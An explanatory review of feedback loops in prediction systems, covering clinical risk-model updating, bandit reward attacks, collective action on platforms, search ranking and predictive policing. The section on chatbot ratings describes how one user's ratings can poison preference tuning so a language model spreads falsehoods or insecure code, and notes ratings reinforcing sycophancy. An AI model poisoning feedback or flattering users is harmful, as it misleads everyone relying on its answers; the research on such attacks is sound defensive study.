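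In the setting they study, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on historical data and remains so after deployment, then for every group either the treatment has not changed or the change makes no difference to the outcome. A hospital that requires calibration to stay unchanged is therefore selecting for models that have no effect on outcomes. For example, if a model predicts that 40% of a group will die, it stays calibrated only if 40% still die after deployment, which means it didn't help that group on average.

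The theorem applies to a model that nobody updates. Retraining can restore calibration by fitting the model to the new death rates, but those rates include the effects of the treatment decisions.

The direction of the error is more informative than its size, because more deaths than predicted could mean that the model is causing harm, and fewer could mean that it is helping. But this is effectively a comparison of outcomes before and after deployment, and other things may also have changed, such as the staff, the available drugs or the severity of the cases.

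### Approving models on accuracy

Developers generally cite a model's accuracy in validation studies to justify adding it to a treatment protocol. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examined guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency. Both agencies ask for monitoring after deployment, but the monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance. A regulator following that approach could keep a harmful model because its AUC had risen, or withdraw a beneficial one because its AUC had fallen.

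Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers get the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This measures the effect of introducing the model, whether or not its accuracy changes.

Even a good trial result is specific to how the model was used. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the use of a model from the clinician's decision and from the delivery of the treatment, because clinicians may modify a recommendation and patients may not receive what the clinician ordered. Suppose only half of the high-risk patients in the hospital example get the extra care, and that it works equally well for all of them. Deaths in that group would fall to 30% instead of 20%, and the AUC would be 0.57 instead of 0.50, so the model would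 look more accurate when the hospital acted on it less thoroughly.

### False alarms that come true

The models in the cases so far stay fixed. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) ran some of the earliest simulations of what happens when a hospital keeps updating its model. They used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, in which roughly 10% of patients died.

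In one scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the record, and the next version of the model learns from it. Wrongly predicting survival doesn't create a loop in this scenario, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies after receiving it, and the record shows the error.

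In their main experiments, Adam and colleagues set the model's initial false positive rate at 20%, meaning that it flags 20% of the patients who would otherwise survive. Of 1,000 new patients, 100 would die anyway, and the model flags 180 of the 900 who would survive. If doctors always trust it, all 180 die, and the hospital records 280 deaths instead of 100.

After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the threshold for flagging patients to keep the false positive rate in the records at 20%. But the 180 flagged patients who died no longer count as false positives. This simplified calculation assumes that the model always ranks patients in the same order and that only the latest records determine the threshold. The records contain 720 survivors, so the new threshold flags 20% of them, or 144, in addition to the original 180. The model would then flag 324 of 900 would-be survivors, or 36%.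 After two more updates, it would flag 59%.

The simulation also included the original training data when setting the threshold, which slows this growth. Even so, with full trust the false positive rate kept rising as updates accumulated. In a test of logistic regression, the AUC stayed stable during this rise because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on where the threshold lies. In a separate comparison, calibration was worse after updating than before.

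The rise in the false positive rate depended heavily on how the hospital updated the model. It was fastest when each update was a small adjustment based only on the newest records, and slowest when the updates used all the data, including the original training set. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst methods. An earlier study of the same hospital had recommended it because it adapted quickly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. An update method that works for ordinary concept drift can therefore make a feedback loop worse.

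When there was no feedback loop, updating a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was better than not updating it. With the loop, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated had a higher AUC than one the hospital kept updating.

### Clinicians' trust

Adam and colleagues then varied how often doctors followed the model, from 50% of the time to always. False positives rose considerably more slowly when doctors followed it less often. In the example of 1,000 patients, following half of the false alarms would add 90 deaths in the first round instead of 180. The doctors' own false positive rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%, mattered much less than the model's.

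In a more realistic version, the simulated doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. Trust equaled one minus that rate, measured on the original training data, which the loop had not altered. This slowed the problem for XGBoost but not for a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose quickly, so its false positive rate on the old data fell and the doctors trusted it more. Doctors who judge a model by its performance on past cases may therefore miss a problem that affects new ones.

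Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case. A real hospital would probably notice if its recorded deaths nearly tripled, and many patients in palliative care would die whatever a model predicted. The results show how a loop could grow, but they are weak evidence of how fast loops grow in practice.

### Detecting the loop and removing suspect records

Adam and colleagues proposed a test based on the true positive rate, the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. False alarms that come true raise this share. If the model originally flagged 60 of the 100 deaths in the example, it would then appear to have flagged 240 of 280, raising the share from 60% to 86%. A t-test, a standard method for comparing two averages, checks whether the rise is larger than chance would explain.

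They tried the test on XGBoost models, this time without resetting the threshold.

| Initial false positive rate | Training patients | New patients needed to detect the loop | False positive rate at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

With 1,000 training patients, the test detected the loop before the false positive rate had risen noticeably. The larger training set contained enough correct records to outweigh the altered ones for a while. With 100 training patients, the rate had already more than doubled in every case by the time the test detected the loop, even though detection took no more than 40 new patients.

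These figures are probably optimistic for a real hospital. Forty patients would normally include only about four deaths, so detection that quick depends on false alarms reliably coming true. Adam and colleagues also shuffled the records, which removed changes over time that could raise or lower the true positive rate on their own. The test detects only increases in that rate, so it would miss a model that lowers the rate by preventing the deaths it predicts.

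A hospital that suspects a feedback loop can leave out doubtful records when it next updates the model. Adam and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with an ideal method that removes exactly the records the model had corrupted. Discarding the records of every patient the model had flagged came closest to the ideal. Discarding records of deaths at random until the number of deaths returned to the expected level worked nearly as well. The most sophisticated method, which discarded the records of flagged patients about whom the model was least confident, did worse than random removal.

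Discarding all flagged patients prevents the model from learning anything new about the patients it scores as most at risk. The result may also be specific to this hospital's data. Adam and colleagues note that discarding flagged patients improved the AUC even when there was no feedback loop to correct.

### Updating a score that has worked

A feedback loop can also bias an updated model when treatment succeeds. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare the problem to influenza vaccination. High risk in an unvaccinated population justifies a vaccination campaign. A later assessment would show little influenza, and someone who did not account for the campaign might conclude that vaccination was unnecessary.

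The first version of a risk score estimates what happens to patients under ordinary care. The second version is trained on patients whose doctors had already seen the first score, so it estimates the risk that remains after those doctors have acted. If the hospital then replaces the first version with the second, which Liley and colleagues call naive updating, doctors mistake the remaining risk for the risk under ordinary care.

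Suppose a patient's risk of emergency admission is 60% under ordinary care, and doctors who see the patient's risk score cut the risk by half a percentage point for every point of predicted risk. The first score is 60%, so they cut the risk to 30%. The second score is therefore 30%, so doctors give less care and the risk rises to 45%. Later scores are 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%.

At 40%, the score accurately predicts patients' risk when doctors respond to it, which makes the model stable in the sense of performative prediction. If the hospital had kept the original score, doctors would have provided more care and patients' risk would have been only 30%. If doctors responded twice as strongly, the score would alternate between 60% and 0% forever, and patients would get intensive care one year and none the next.

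Liley and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that a higher score always prompts more intervention and that intervention always lowers risk. Repeated naive updating then has only one equilibrium. Scores settle there if doctors' responses and their effects are weak enough, and otherwise tend towards an oscillation between two values. Even when the scores settle, they do not generally lead to the best use of a limited budget for care.

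They also show that a better model can look worse. A new model might predict more accurately for patients under ordinary care, but on patients whose treatment already responds to the existing score, it can be less accurate than its predecessor was. The hospital may then decide against using it.

One remedy is to model the treatment as well as the outcome. This usually requires observing patients several times between the prediction and the outcome, so that the records show what the doctors changed. Another is to specify the intervention for each score in advance, so that the developer knows how patients were treated. A hospital could also keep a holdout group of patients who are treated without the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that the updating problem is otherwise inevitable for scores that guide interventions in complex systems.

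### Hospital models that interfere with one another

A hospital may use many models at once, and each can alter the data the others depend on. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. One model predicted death and another predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The simulations varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked.

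The main measure was specificity, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model does not flag. Vaid and colleagues set the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who did have the outcome.

| Simulated situation | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses the mortality model, then retrains it once | Mortality model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses the kidney model, then builds a mortality model | Mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
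| Hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Successful treatment probably explains much of the loss. The records of patients whom treatment saved still show the blood tests and vital signs of people close to death. A model trained on these records has to distinguish those patients from similar ones who died, but the records don't include how doctors responded to a prediction, which is the information that would separate the two groups.

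The second situation is particularly hard to notice. Another team's kidney model has already changed which patients die, but the team building the mortality model has never deployed one and may have no reason to suspect its data.

The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about adherence and effectiveness, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that they also recommended that developers simulate their updating strategy separately for each hospital that will use the model.

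### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland has faced the updating problem at national scale. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission) estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland has calculated version 3 scores every month since 2012–13, and Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland* reports that they cover about 80% of residents. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care for those at high risk.

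*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4 of the tool, trained on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. It raised the AUC only from 0.781 to 0.799, but among the 50,000 people with the highest scores, it correctly identified about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the earlier version did.

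GPs could see version 3 scores throughout the years covered by version 4's training data. Suppose version 3 gives patients with a certain combination of illnesses a score of 40%, and extra care from their GPs lowers the actual rate to 25%. Version 4 would learn that these patients have a 25% risk. If it simply replaced version 3, GPs might withdraw the care that had lowered the risk.

The developers considered asking GPs to look at the version 3 score, act on it, and only then look at version 4. This would match the conditions in version 4's training data, where GPs had already responded to version 3. The developers judged this impractical and proposed showing GPs only the higher of the two scores, which would keep the patients in the example at 40%.

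This protects patients whose risk version 4 underestimates, provided that version 3 still gives them a high score. Taking the higher of two estimates raises scores on average, which slightly reduces discrimination and calibration. It also requires running version 3, a model from 2012, indefinitely. A future version 5 would have the same problem, since its training data would reflect care that the combined score had prompted.

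Nobody knows how large the bias in version 4 is. Version 3 was available across Scotland, so the developers had no comparable patients whose GPs lacked access to it and could not measure how much GPs' responses to it had reduced admissions. SPARRA is a real example of developers anticipating a feedback loop, but it is not evidence that one harmed patients.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the versions. When their scores differed by more than ten percentage points, version 4 was better calibrated. Better statistical methods and newer data could explain this, but so could GPs acting on version 3. Version 4 learned from admission rates that already reflected any such action, while version 3 was designed to predict risk without it.

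Public Health Scotland plans to keep version 4 fixed rather than retrain it each month, and to recalculate people's scores from fresh records, as it did with version 3. In a test of this approach, a model trained on data up to May 2014 predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015. Replacing the model only once in many years limits how often the bias can enter it, but each replacement still needs a safeguard.

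Fewer admissions would not prove that patients were healthier, either. The developers point out that giving people with mild asthma long-term steroid tablets would reduce emergency admissions, but the side effects could do more harm than the admissions prevented.

### Choosing a remedy in intensive care

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reviews the problem in intensive care, where prediction and treatment are more closely linked than anywhere else in the hospital. It describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model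 gives similar patients a 0% chance.

This is also a case of selective labels. ECMO might improve enough to save many of these patients, but the hospital would never find out because none of them receive it.

Another example is a model for patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. It warns when a patient's blood pressure is likely to become dangerously low within six hours, and doctors respond immediately with fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops and the warning counts as a false alarm. The more effective the treatment, the less accurate the model may therefore appear, and doctors may stop using it.

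Balcarcel and colleagues compare four ways for developers to respond. Cluster randomised trials measure the effect on patients directly, but they are expensive and can take several years, and by then the model may be out of date. Continual updating keeps a model current, but developers have little guidance on how to do it without introducing new bias. Balcarcel and colleagues regard ignoring the effects of treatment, and hoping that any loop is weak, as the least desirable option.

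The remaining option is prediction under intervention, in which a model estimates a patient's outcome separately for each possible treatment. In the hospital example at the start, such a model would estimate that high-risk patients have a 40% chance of dying with treatment and 60% without it, so doctors could see that treatment was worthwhile despite the poor prognosis. In the radiotherapy example, it would predict which tumours respond. Data from randomised trials is ideal for building these models. Ordinary hospital records can substitute only if they include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

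*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review of models used in hospitals, found that many had a high risk of bias and that developers may lack a plan for updating them. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for such models, doesn't require developers to report how predictions and the resulting treatment might affect a model's later performance.

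They also recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians usually follow the advice, a fall in the model's accuracy may mean that the model is working. But van Amsterdam's table includes cases where the AUC falls because of harm, such as when doctors stop giving a useful treatment to low-risk patients. Adherence records can show that a model changed patients' care, but judging whether the change helped requires evidence about the treatment.

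## Experiments in exploiting a feedback loop

Anyone who can add a few false records to a predictive system's data may be able to steer the system through its feedback loop. The false records change what the system does next, which changes what it records, and the new records then support the false ones.

The two-district urn illustrates this, although the figures come from simple arithmetic, not a study of an attack. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime and the log starts with ten records from each. If someone adds ten false records for A, then A has 20 of the 30 records, and its expected long-run share of patrols rises from 50% to 67%. If the log had started with 500 records from each district, the same ten false records would raise A's expected share to only 50.5%.

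Without a loop, even the larger effect would fade. If officers divided their time evenly regardless of the log, 1,000 further discoveries would bring A's share of the smaller log down from 67% to 50.5%. In the urn model, officers go to A more often because of the false records and discover real crimes there, so A's share stays at 67% on average. After 1,000 discoveries, only ten of the 1,030 records are false, so deleting them would lower A's share by less than half a percentage point.

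The final split is also weak evidence of tampering. Even when the starting records are untampered, with ten each, A gets at least two-thirds of the patrols by chance in about 6% of runs.

### Systems that learn by trial

A news site can choose which article to show each visitor by trying several and recording who clicks. Computer scientists call software that learns this way a bandit algorithm, after the slot machine nicknamed the "one-armed bandit", and each option an arm. The algorithm records a reward, such as a click, only for the arm it chose, so its data consist of selective labels.

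*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attacker can take control of such a system by changing the rewards it receives by only a small total amount. The attacker sees which arm the algorithm chose and what reward it earned, and can change that reward before the algorithm receives it, but cannot change the choice itself and doesn't know the arms' true average rewards. The aim is to make the algorithm choose one inferior arm almost every time.

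The attacker lowers the rewards from every arm except the target, which makes the target look best. The algorithm then keeps choosing the target, and the attacker has to act again only when the algorithm goes back to check another arm. Apart from these checks, a good bandit algorithm soon stops choosing arms that look poor, so the total manipulation needed over T rounds grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T.

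These checks become rare. One of the two algorithms that Jun and colleagues attacked usually chooses the arm with the best record, but sometimes picks one at random. If the chance of a random pick in round t is 1/t, the expected number of such picks in T rounds is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T

which is roughly the natural logarithm of T plus 0.58. With two arms, half of these picks land on the target anyway. The attacker therefore has to act about five times in 10,000 rounds and about eight times in 10 million. Raising the target's rewards instead would be far more expensive, because the attacker would have to do it in nearly every round.

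In a simulation with two arms, the algorithm chose the inferior one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without one. The other algorithm, UCB, favours arms it has tried less often. Under attack, it chose the inferior arm in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack.

Later research strengthened the result. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, describes an attack on UCB in which the total change to the rewards grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proves a first lower bound on the total change any such attack needs. Some bandit algorithms have guarantees that hold even if an opponent chooses the rewards, but *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that attackers can steer these algorithms too. The guarantees assume that the algorithm receives the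 real rewards, so they don't protect against false ones.

These attacks require unusual access, since the attacker must read and alter data inside the system. Jun and colleagues also let the attacker make changes of any size, whereas a site either records a click or doesn't. They mention a more robust algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues, but its protection assumes that the attacker prepares the changes before the algorithm chooses an arm.

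### Ratings that change a language model for everyone

Ordinary users of a chatbot cannot alter other people's data, but they can rate the chatbot's answers. Many companies use these ratings for preference tuning, which is training that makes a language model more likely to give answers like those users rated highly. Developers have often considered this low risk because they expected preference tuning to affect a model's tone more than its knowledge, and because each user supplies a tiny share of the ratings.

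*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could change the answers that everyone else receives. The simulated attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but the model produces every answer. The attacker gets the model to sometimes state a falsehood and rates the answer highly when it does. After the next round of tuning, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who ask ordinary questions.

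The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the standard setting, the researchers tuned it on 2,000 examples, 10% from the attack and the rest from a public dataset that represented ordinary feedback. They then measured how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer.

| What the attacker promoted | Questions with two possible answers | Open-ended questions |
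|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack (5% before) | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Model kept its original answers |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the two-answer questions, so a score of 51% means the model went from rejecting the invented animal to having no clear preference. That is a large change, but it falls short of favouring the false claim. On the open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, the two factual attacks failed even when 40% of 5,000 examples were malicious. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model gave a false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do, such as writing careless code, than to make it contradict what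 it has learned.

The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. One hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect in the financial-news test, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when the data also included 10,000 ordinary examples. The ordinary feedback did little to counteract the attack, probably because it concerned other subjects. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably miss the problem.

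When the researchers wrote the false examples directly into the training data, the model gave the false answer in 97% of two-answer questions and 93% of open-ended ones. This shows that preference tuning can change factual answers, and that lacking direct access to the data limits an attacker somewhat. The attack was also much weaker with a second tuning method, at 11% for two-answer questions and 5% for open-ended ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' effects as comparable.

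The researchers also showed that users could get GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, to produce the chosen statements, but they did not retrain it. Companies may filter ratings in ways that would block the attack. The experiments covered only one round of tuning, so they do not show whether a changed model would attract further ratings that reinforce the falsehood.

Ratings can also reinforce a fault that no attacker planted. In *PRISM-X* (2026), preference tuning made models more sycophantic, and users' ratings then rewarded the sycophancy again. This resembles the 2025 incident in which ChatGPT became excessively flattering.

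### False preferences in image models

Some image generators offer several pictures for each request and let the user pick one. If the company trains its next model on the chosen pictures, the loop gradually shifts the model towards what users like. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, examine what happens if a rival company pays people to choose pictures that real users dislike.

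Let φ be the share of choices that the rival's recruits make. If each person chooses from a very large number of pictures, a picture's share of the next model's output is its current share multiplied by

(1 − φ) × w/W + φ × v/V

Here w is the weight that honest users give the picture and W is their average weight over everything the model currently produces. The corresponding weights for the recruits are v and V.

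For example, suppose a model produces equal numbers of two kinds of picture. Honest users are three times as likely to choose the first kind as the second, and the recruits have exactly the opposite preference. Repeatedly applying the formula gives these results:

| Share of choices made by recruits | First kind after one round | First kind in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 100% |
| 20% | 65% | 100% |
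| 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With up to a quarter of the choices, the recruits only delay the outcome that honest users want. Beyond that, they change it permanently.

Wei and Zhang prove that, more generally, the model still converges on what honest users like most if the pictures that recruits favour tend to be ones that honest users also like. If the two sets of preferences are negatively correlated, it may or may not converge. In the 20% row of the table, the guarantee doesn't apply, but the honest users prevail anyway.

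A well-planned attack did more damage in their experiments. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and simulated users who liked aeroplanes most, cars next and so on down to trucks. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 images, and a second model, trained on comparisons between images, selected 25,000 of them to retrain the first. The attack reversed the preferences in 20% of the comparisons.

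With honest comparisons, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. When the researchers reversed the comparisons they had selected to do the most harm, it ended up producing mostly images from unpopular classes, such as horses and ships. Reversing 20% at random had a weaker effect that varied greatly from run to run. The targeted attack probably did more harm than the simple example suggests because the corrupted second model made all the selections, including those that honest users would have made correctly.

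Images were scored on a scale from 1 to 10, where aeroplanes score 10. After one round, the average image scored 6.4 with honest comparisons and between 5.5 and 5.6 under the targeted attacks. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so the attacks initially did little more than cancel the improvement honest users would have brought. The score under attack fell further in later rounds.

A common way to stabilise models that train on their own output is to add real data each time. Wei and Zhang tried mixtures that were 20%, 50% and 80% real images. These brought the output closer to the mix of classes in the real images, but did not bring back the classes that users preferred, because the real images contain no information about what users like. Their formula for the worst possible loss contains the same factor as Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias, so the possible loss shrinks as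 the share of real data rises.

The images looked about as good with the attack as without it, so checking their quality would not reveal the attack. Filtering out unusual choices might help monitor for poisoned feedback, but it could also discard the genuine preferences of minority groups.

The plain-language summary of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* describes these manipulations as small, but 20% of all comparisons would be a very large number on a popular service. The rival would also need access to the other company's images and a good estimate of its users' tastes. The experiments assume that the attacker knows how many of the false preferences will get through, which a real attacker might not know.

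### Organised users

People whom a system treats badly can also exploit its feedback loop. Freelancers, drivers and musicians depend on platforms that rank them, but one person's data barely affects the ranking. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a group of users coordinates changes to its own data to steer what the platform's model learns.

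Suppose a share α of users add an unusual mark to their records and attach a label of their choice, such as "highly qualified". They succeed to the extent that the trained model gives this label to any record with the mark. If the platform trains the best possible classifier, the success rate is at least

1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α

where ξ is the share of other people's records that fall among the marked ones by coincidence. The number Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those records point to a different label. If one record in 10,000 has the mark by coincidence, a group of 0.1% of users succeeds at least 90% of the time, even when Δ is 1. If the mark is ten times as common, the group needs about 1% of users for the same guarantee.

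The group therefore only has to outweigh the evidence that conflicts with its own, however large the rest of the dataset is. This may explain why attackers in the two poisoning studies needed such different amounts of false data. The ordinary ratings in Hillel and colleagues' study had little to do with the attacker's subject, but the honest users in Wei and Zhang's study judged the same kinds of images as the attackers.

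Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. When the group changed both the text and the tags of its résumés, it could control the model's output almost perfectly with fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data.

Users often cannot change the label. When the group changed only the text, it had to do so in about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. The model then listed that skill for marked résumés, but did not reliably rank it first. The group did better after the researchers randomised some of the labels, which weakened the competing evidence. It also did better when the researchers trained the model longer, so a platform that improves its model's fit to the data may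 make the model easier to steer.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans trying to promote a new song through music recommendations. The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to millions of users, but trained it themselves on a public collection of a million Spotify playlists. Each fan added the song to one of their own playlists, and the group coordinated where in the playlist it went.

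As few as 60 playlists, less than 0.01% of the data, could get the song up to 25 times as many recommendations as its share of playlists would suggest. This was 40 times as many as the average song with the same number of appearances received. The song would still reach only about one playlist in 670. Placing it at the same position in every playlist had little effect, so the gain came from coordination.

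Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's new recommendations displaced a song that the listener would have found relevant. The losses were spread over artists of varying popularity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) presents this kind of action as a way to counter imbalances of power when people cannot change a model directly. But the method is not restricted to struggling artists, and a star with millions of fans could organise a larger group.

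Several groups may also act at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) points out that two groups' campaigns can clash or reinforce each other even if neither group knows about the other. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives limits on success that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' size and strategy, and confirms them on artificial data and US census records. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), members' mistakes reduced a group's success, especially mistakes that affected the labels. Organisers may therefore do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people.

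Members may face risks when they alter their data, so *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops ways for a group to estimate its effect before acting. Recruiting members is also difficult, because people who don't join may still benefit. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) links this free-rider problem to older research on collective action, notably by the economist Mancur Olson.

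Hardt and colleagues include free-riding in a simple model. Suppose joining lowers a member's payoff by 0.3, on a scale where complete success is worth 1 to each member, and outsiders get half the benefit members get. Every user then gains by joining if the group's success rate exceeds 0.6, so the group can sustain itself. Below that rate, it needs outside support or members with other reasons to join.

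### Attempts on real platforms

The résumé and playlist experiments changed copies of data, and no live platform learned from the results. There is also evidence that people have tried to influence live systems. Hardt and colleagues cite research on social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the attention would not lead the platform's algorithm to promote the posts. They also cite a 2014 case in which people created bots to influence a navigation service that relies on drivers' reports.

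These examples show that people try to influence what algorithms learn, but they don't show how much people succeed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* also mentions work on how drivers could raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. As with the playlists, a strategy that works in a study may fail on a live service that detects it or changes its model.

### Operators who shift behaviour

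A platform's operator has more influence than any group of users because it decides what everyone sees. An operator that profits from clicks can try to predict what people will click on, or it can arrange the page so that they click on what it prefers. The second approach changes people's behaviour, which changes the data used for later predictions.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of a firm's ability to change people's outcomes through its choice of algorithm. Performative power is the largest average change the firm could cause by switching from its current algorithm to another in a specified set. In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power. Personalisation increases this power, while competition and alternatives outside the platform reduce it.

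Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much search engines can influence what people click by rearranging results, without help from the search companies. They built a browser extension that rearranged the results page at random each time a participant searched on Google or Bing. The extension added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice, and did not store their search terms. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, of which about 45,600 were usable. Nearly 99% of these were on Google.

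When the extension left Google's page unchanged, participants clicked on the first ordinary result 43% of the time. When it swapped the first two ordinary results, they clicked on the original first result only 24% of the time, a 44% drop. Moving that result down two places lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points, more than half. Google's performative power over whether someone clicks on the original first result is therefore at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger changes to the page might have had a greater effect.

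The researchers also looked at searches where Google normally displays a box of shopping offers. They compared versions of the page with and without the box and the advertisements.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first ordinary result |
|---|---|
| Adding the shopping box | 23% |
| Adding the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Adding the box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
| Adding the box and advertisements and moving the result down one place | 66% |

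These figures are less certain than the main result because only 3.2% of the recorded events involved a shopping box. The researchers had also contacted the participants personally rather than taking a random sample of search users. But the European Commission had found an effect of similar size in the UK when a result moved down two places, which suggests that the main finding isn't specific to this group.

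The Commission's figure comes from its case about Google's live search engine. In 2017, the Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion because Google had favoured its own comparison shopping service. Google had moved rival services down the ordinary results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's General Court dismissed Google's challenge, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. The browser experiment shows that such changes can redirect many clicks, but it doesn't measure how many clicks Google's rivals lost, because it imitated milder versions of this conduct several years later.

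The experiment also suggests how a ranking could reinforce its own order, because whichever of the top three results the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results only by clicks would therefore tend to keep its initial order, which would be close to stable in the sense of performative prediction. Clicks still contained some information about relevance, because Google's original first result received more clicks when placed first than the original second or third result did. Participants' clicks did not change the order of later results, so the experiment measured the influence that could drive a feedback loop but did not test the loop itself.

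## What trials and records of deployed systems show

Outside simulations, researchers have mostly studied how predictions affect people, which is only half of the loop. They have focused on this half because a few months of comparing people who get a prediction with people who don't can be enough to measure it. Observing the complete loop takes longer because the system has to learn from the new records, and researchers then need to know what it would have predicted without those records.

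### Arrests in Los Angeles

Police in Los Angeles tested the forecasting method behind PredPol in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the algorithm separately marked 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, on a map, and a random draw determined which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. They patrolled the boxes when they had spare time.

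*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported how the patrols affected crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined the arrest records for racial bias. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes.

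| Division | Arrests in the division (analyst days, algorithm days) | Arrests in the boxes (analyst days, algorithm days) | Arrests per 100 crimes in the boxes (analyst days, algorithm days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 and 1,092 | 33 and 61 | 14.9 and 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 and 1,531 | 34 and 57 | 7.0 and 5.6 |
| Southwest | 2,840 and 2,702 | 102 and 208 | 10.3 and 10.7 |

(The North Hollywood figures allow for its smaller number of algorithm days.)

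On days when the algorithm chose the boxes, arrests inside them roughly doubled, while total arrests hardly changed. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per crime stayed level or fell.

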